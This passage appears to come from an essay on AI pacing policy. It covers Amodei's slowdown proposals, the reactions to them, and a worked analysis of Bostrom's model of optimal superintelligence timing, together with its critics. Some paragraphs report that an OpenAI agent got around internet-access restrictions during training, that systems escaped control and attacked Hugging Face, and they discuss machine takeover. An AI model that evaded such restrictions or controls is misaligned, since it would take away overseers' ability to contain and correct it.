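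Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws takes time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too.

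Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that each company could handle the problem itself without an industry-wide slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto adds that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

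OpenAI stopped work again in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

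These events support the claim that institutions react to what AI does, but the quickest reactions were voluntary. The accord came roughly eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At the end of November, more than four months after the disclosure, Amodei still described his proposals as an early outline of possible federal legislation.

The outline would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators by law. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Regulators could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not propose values for them.

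Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had much the same access to new Claude models as employees since mid-October.

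Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly doesn't help and the driver has to stop. He assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei hoped for, provided each wait delays the next model.

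Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz supports many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would bind a company determined to evade them. He thinks a careless developer could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law, and that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

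### What the proposals would slow

Most of these measures would slow capabilities research while safety research continues, an approach called differential technological development. Anthropic's wait applies only to research that improves capabilities. Amodei's proposed law explicitly exempts safety work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. A person can support differential technological development and still think that slowing both kinds of research equally would achieve nothing.

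The difference is easy to see if dangerous AI is two years away and researchers do one unit of safety work a year.

| Change in pace | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then | Years for lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capabilities research at half speed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All AI research at half speed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All AI research at double speed | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Slowing only capabilities research doubles both the safety work and the time for lawmaking, while a uniform slowdown adds only time for lawmaking. Amodei's main argument, that developers could use an extra year or two to advance alignment, therefore doesn't support a uniform slowdown, but his briefer argument that society needs more time for public deliberation does support one.

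OpenAI's September pause was closer to uniform, because as worded it covered evaluation as well as training. But the company was trying to contain systems that had already escaped its controls. Its decision is evidence that running such systems is dangerous, as in Gan's framework, and gives little evidence about whether politicians would use a slower decade well.

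## Whose interests decide whether sooner is better

Extra years before superhuman AI may help lawmakers, but people die during those years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that superintelligence, his term for superhuman AI, could prevent many of them. How heavily these deaths weigh against delay depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view judges an outcome by how it affects people who already exist, while an impersonal view gives equal weight to people who may never be born. People who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about how soon superhuman AI should arrive.

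### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this fits better than some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many healthy years. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, if the patient lives long enough.

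Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people alive now can expect about 40 more years on average, since the world's life expectancy is 73 and its median age is just over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is longer than the 40 years they can expect without it as long as x is below 97 percent.

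More generally, launching raises expected quality-adjusted life if the risk is below

1 − (q₀ × L₀)/(q₁ × L₁),

where L₀ and L₁ are the years people can expect without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of those years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. When a reader took the first result to mean that a 97 percent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that it showed only which risks would raise life expectancy. It ignores, for example, who gains and who loses.

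### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose launching today would carry a risk p₀, and research reduces this risk at a continuous rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The wait that gives them the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

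or no wait at all if the result is negative. The table gives the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports if safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left and adds another.

| Risk of launching today | Basic model | Later years count 3% less per year | Life becomes twice as good | Extra years matter less in a long life |
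|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

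In the basic model, if waiting is worthwhile at all, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19 percent. Another year of research would then cut the risk by just under 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so about as many people would die because of the wait as would be saved by it.

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. If research cut the risk by 90 percent a year, people facing a 50 percent risk should wait only 1.7 years. If research made no progress, waiting would not reduce the risk, and under the basic model, it would be best to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 percent.

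Discounting lengthens the wait because distant centuries of life count for less relative to the years people already expect. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. The last column reflects that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. If extra years matter less to someone who already has many, gambling to get them makes less sense.

Raising the figure of 1,400 years to a million would only raise the risk at which people stop waiting from 18.6 to 19.2 percent in the basic column, because once life after the launch is very long, the main concern is surviving to enjoy it. Some readers had called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one thought that a million years would make an immediate launch the best choice in the model in nearly every case.

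The assumed death rate matters more. A rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late in that period, when today's young people are old. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, and more realistic death rates would lengthen the waits in the table.

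### Giving priority to the worse off

The best date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that if society gives extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of public policy recommend, it should launch sooner than the table suggests.

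Bostrom considers the objection that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so further years add little. On this view, the young have the strongest claim to protection, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. The best launch date would then be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they now tend to bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might cure. Even under present conditions, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

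### Quick to build, slow to launch

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable enough to launch, then a burst once researchers can study that system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few weeks or months, then at 25 percent a year for about a year. After that, progress slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

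The best plan in most of these scenarios is to pause for some months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. It is often best to shorten the period before the system exists as well, if possible. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan in the model is to launch after 1.3 years, including any pause. With safety tests, developers could launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

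Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, governments might exempt military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

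During the plan's pause, developers hold back the system while safety research continues, which is differential technological development rather than uniform acceleration. The plan also speeds up the early period because safety research is more productive later. This resembles Christiano's argument that later years are worth more than early ones.

### What living people gain if the risk stays the same

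If a uniform speed-up leaves the risk unchanged, people alive today gain, because fewer of them die before superintelligence arrives. On a person-affecting view, the argument that speed has no effect on risk therefore supports speeding up.

Bostrom's basic model can show the size of the gain. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away and carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone (both figures are invented). The last two columns of the table show the highest risk at which living people would do at least as well as at the present speed. One column uses Bostrom's pre-launch death rate of 2.5 percent a year, and the other uses today's actual rate of about 0.8 percent.

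| Speed of all AI research | Years until launch | Expected further life at 20% risk (Bostrom's death rate) | Highest acceptable risk, Bostrom's death rate | Highest acceptable risk, today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 695 years | None | 14% |
| Present | 10 | 881 years | 20% | 20% |
| Double | 5 | 993 years | 29% | 23% |
| Four times | 2.5 | 1,055 years | 33% | 24% |

Living people gain 112 years of expected life at double speed if the risk stays at 20 percent. They would still gain if the faster pace raised the risk to nearly 29 percent, or to 23 percent at today's death rate. At half speed and Bostrom's death rate, they would lose even if the delay removed all risk from the launch. The realistic limits are probably between those in the two columns, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

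All these gains depend on superintelligence curing ageing soon after its launch. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the same speed-up would be worth far less.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues for faster AI development mainly on the grounds that it would benefit people alive today. He expects advanced AI to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people. He doesn't base his case on the distant future because he thinks nobody can predict how the pace of AI will affect it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, even with plenty of data. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of a calculation that it would benefit people over the next billion years.

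Barnett applies the same doubt to safety research. It may make AI systems treat people better in the short term, but he thinks its influence on their values could easily fade. Faster AI may have lasting effects, such as a larger population with lower incomes per person, but he finds these equally speculative. In the near term, he sees no clear reason to rank safety research above acceleration, even for someone who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare.

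A critic in the later debate about Bostrom's paper argued that extinction is an exception to this kind of uncertainty. People can't predict what a country will be like in several centuries, but they know it won't exist if all its people have died. Barnett answers that AI systems could replace humanity with a civilisation of their own, which would be a disaster for people alive today but would not leave the universe empty. Some people reply that a civilisation of unconscious machines would have no value, but Barnett sees no good reason to assume that machines can't be conscious. He adds that anyone who wants to delay AI for this reason must show that the delay would prevent a machine takeover and not merely postpone it.

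He would accept some delays, and would consider waiting a year clearly worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not wait a decade to lower it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's daily figure gives a lower total, about 620 million, but that is still far more than the 80 million or so expected deaths among people now alive that correspond to one percentage point of extinction risk. If only people now alive count, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as are lost during that year.

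Barnett doubts that delay would achieve this much. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that technologies such as aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and corrected the faults they found. He also sees no evidence that today's models are only pretending to behave well. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a reason not to take good behaviour for granted, though it doesn't show that models are pretending in ordinary use. One reader objected that people find it harder to adapt to technology that changes quickly, so learning from use supports steady progress more than haste.

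Another reader suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and holding back general language models. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do much more for health, because medicine also depends on factories, equipment and distribution. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because nobody yet had the industry to supply liquid helium on a large scale. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous. If so, people can't easily speed up the benefits without also speeding up the dangers. His MRI example also suggests that, if factories and hospitals aren't ready, speeding up AI research alone may bring cures forward by less time than it brings AI forward.

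### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today, which he found shocking because he had known Bostrom as a leading defender of future generations. Bostrom states this limitation openly, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom recommend haste and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out the consequences of one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for the choice to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one until later, when it may be too late.

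He also argues that the model measures people's welfare and ignores most of what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He doesn't think they would answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. This is a guess, not a survey result, but the model isn't based on a survey of that question either.

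Häggström would also require consent. He accepts that needing everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The lack of consent is an objection to uniform acceleration even if the acceleration leaves the risk unchanged, because most people have never agreed to take that risk at any speed.

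Readers of Bostrom's paper similarly pointed out that people want their children to live happily, and that many also want the world to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider affection for relatives. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. This reply doesn't cover concern for people not yet born. Bostrom thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis.

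One critic said the paper's assumptions make human extinction acceptable as long as everyone now alive is happy until they die. He pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, to whom they often leave large debts. He thought governments act more as if they aim to help existing citizens than to treat all possible people equally. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Bostrom's evidence supports only the claim that governments care less about future people.

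Even a modest concern for future generations considerably lengthens the best wait before launch in the basic model. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to about 19.6 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 percent.

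In the model, death is the worst result of a failed launch, but one reader feared that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, living people should accept less risk than the model implies. Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom does work through the effects of such a breakthrough. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a reason to launch later.

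Bostrom said in the same discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers, and he noted that governments follow that view even less closely.

### The same choice for the long-term future

On an impersonal view, deaths during a delay matter, but the people alive today are a tiny share of everyone who may ever live. Bostrom left the analysis of this view for future work. In an earlier paper (2003), he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk.

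In the example above, doubling the speed of AI research brings superintelligence five years sooner. By Christiano's estimate, that adds at most five parts in ten billion to the future's value. It may also help people avoid other existential risks, which add up to about half a percentage point over five years at Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year. If superintelligence ended those risks, doubling the speed would be worthwhile only if the risk from AI stayed below about 20.4 percent.

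In the same example, living people would accept a risk of 23 to 29 percent. So if doubling the speed raised the risk from 20 to 22 percent, someone with a person-affecting view should support it and someone with an impersonal view should oppose it, even if they agreed on every number. Halving the speed would be worthwhile for the long-term future if it lowered the risk to 19 percent. For living people, the risk would have to fall to 14 percent, and at Bostrom's death rate no reduction would be enough.

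The best waiting time differs too. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the state risk from other existential dangers against the transition risk of launching superintelligence. In a model of this kind, people should wait as long as another year of safety research removes more risk than the year adds. If other dangers add 0.1 percent risk a year and research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, they should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, this takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's basic model. Safety research may not sustain that pace for so long. If it cut the launch risk by only 2 percent a year, people should launch once that risk fell to about 5 percent.

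Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish decision-makers would accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, because these decision-makers might use them to launch sooner.

If Barnett is right about an AI civilisation, human extinction could be less bad on the impersonal view, but it would have to be almost harmless before an earlier start mattered more. If doubling the speed raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and a future run by AI were worth 99.9 percent as much as a human one, the expected loss would be one part in 100,000 of the future's value. That is 20,000 times the value of starting five years earlier. For someone with an impersonal view, the benefits to living people can therefore decide the matter only if we cannot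 tell whether speed raises or lowers the risk.
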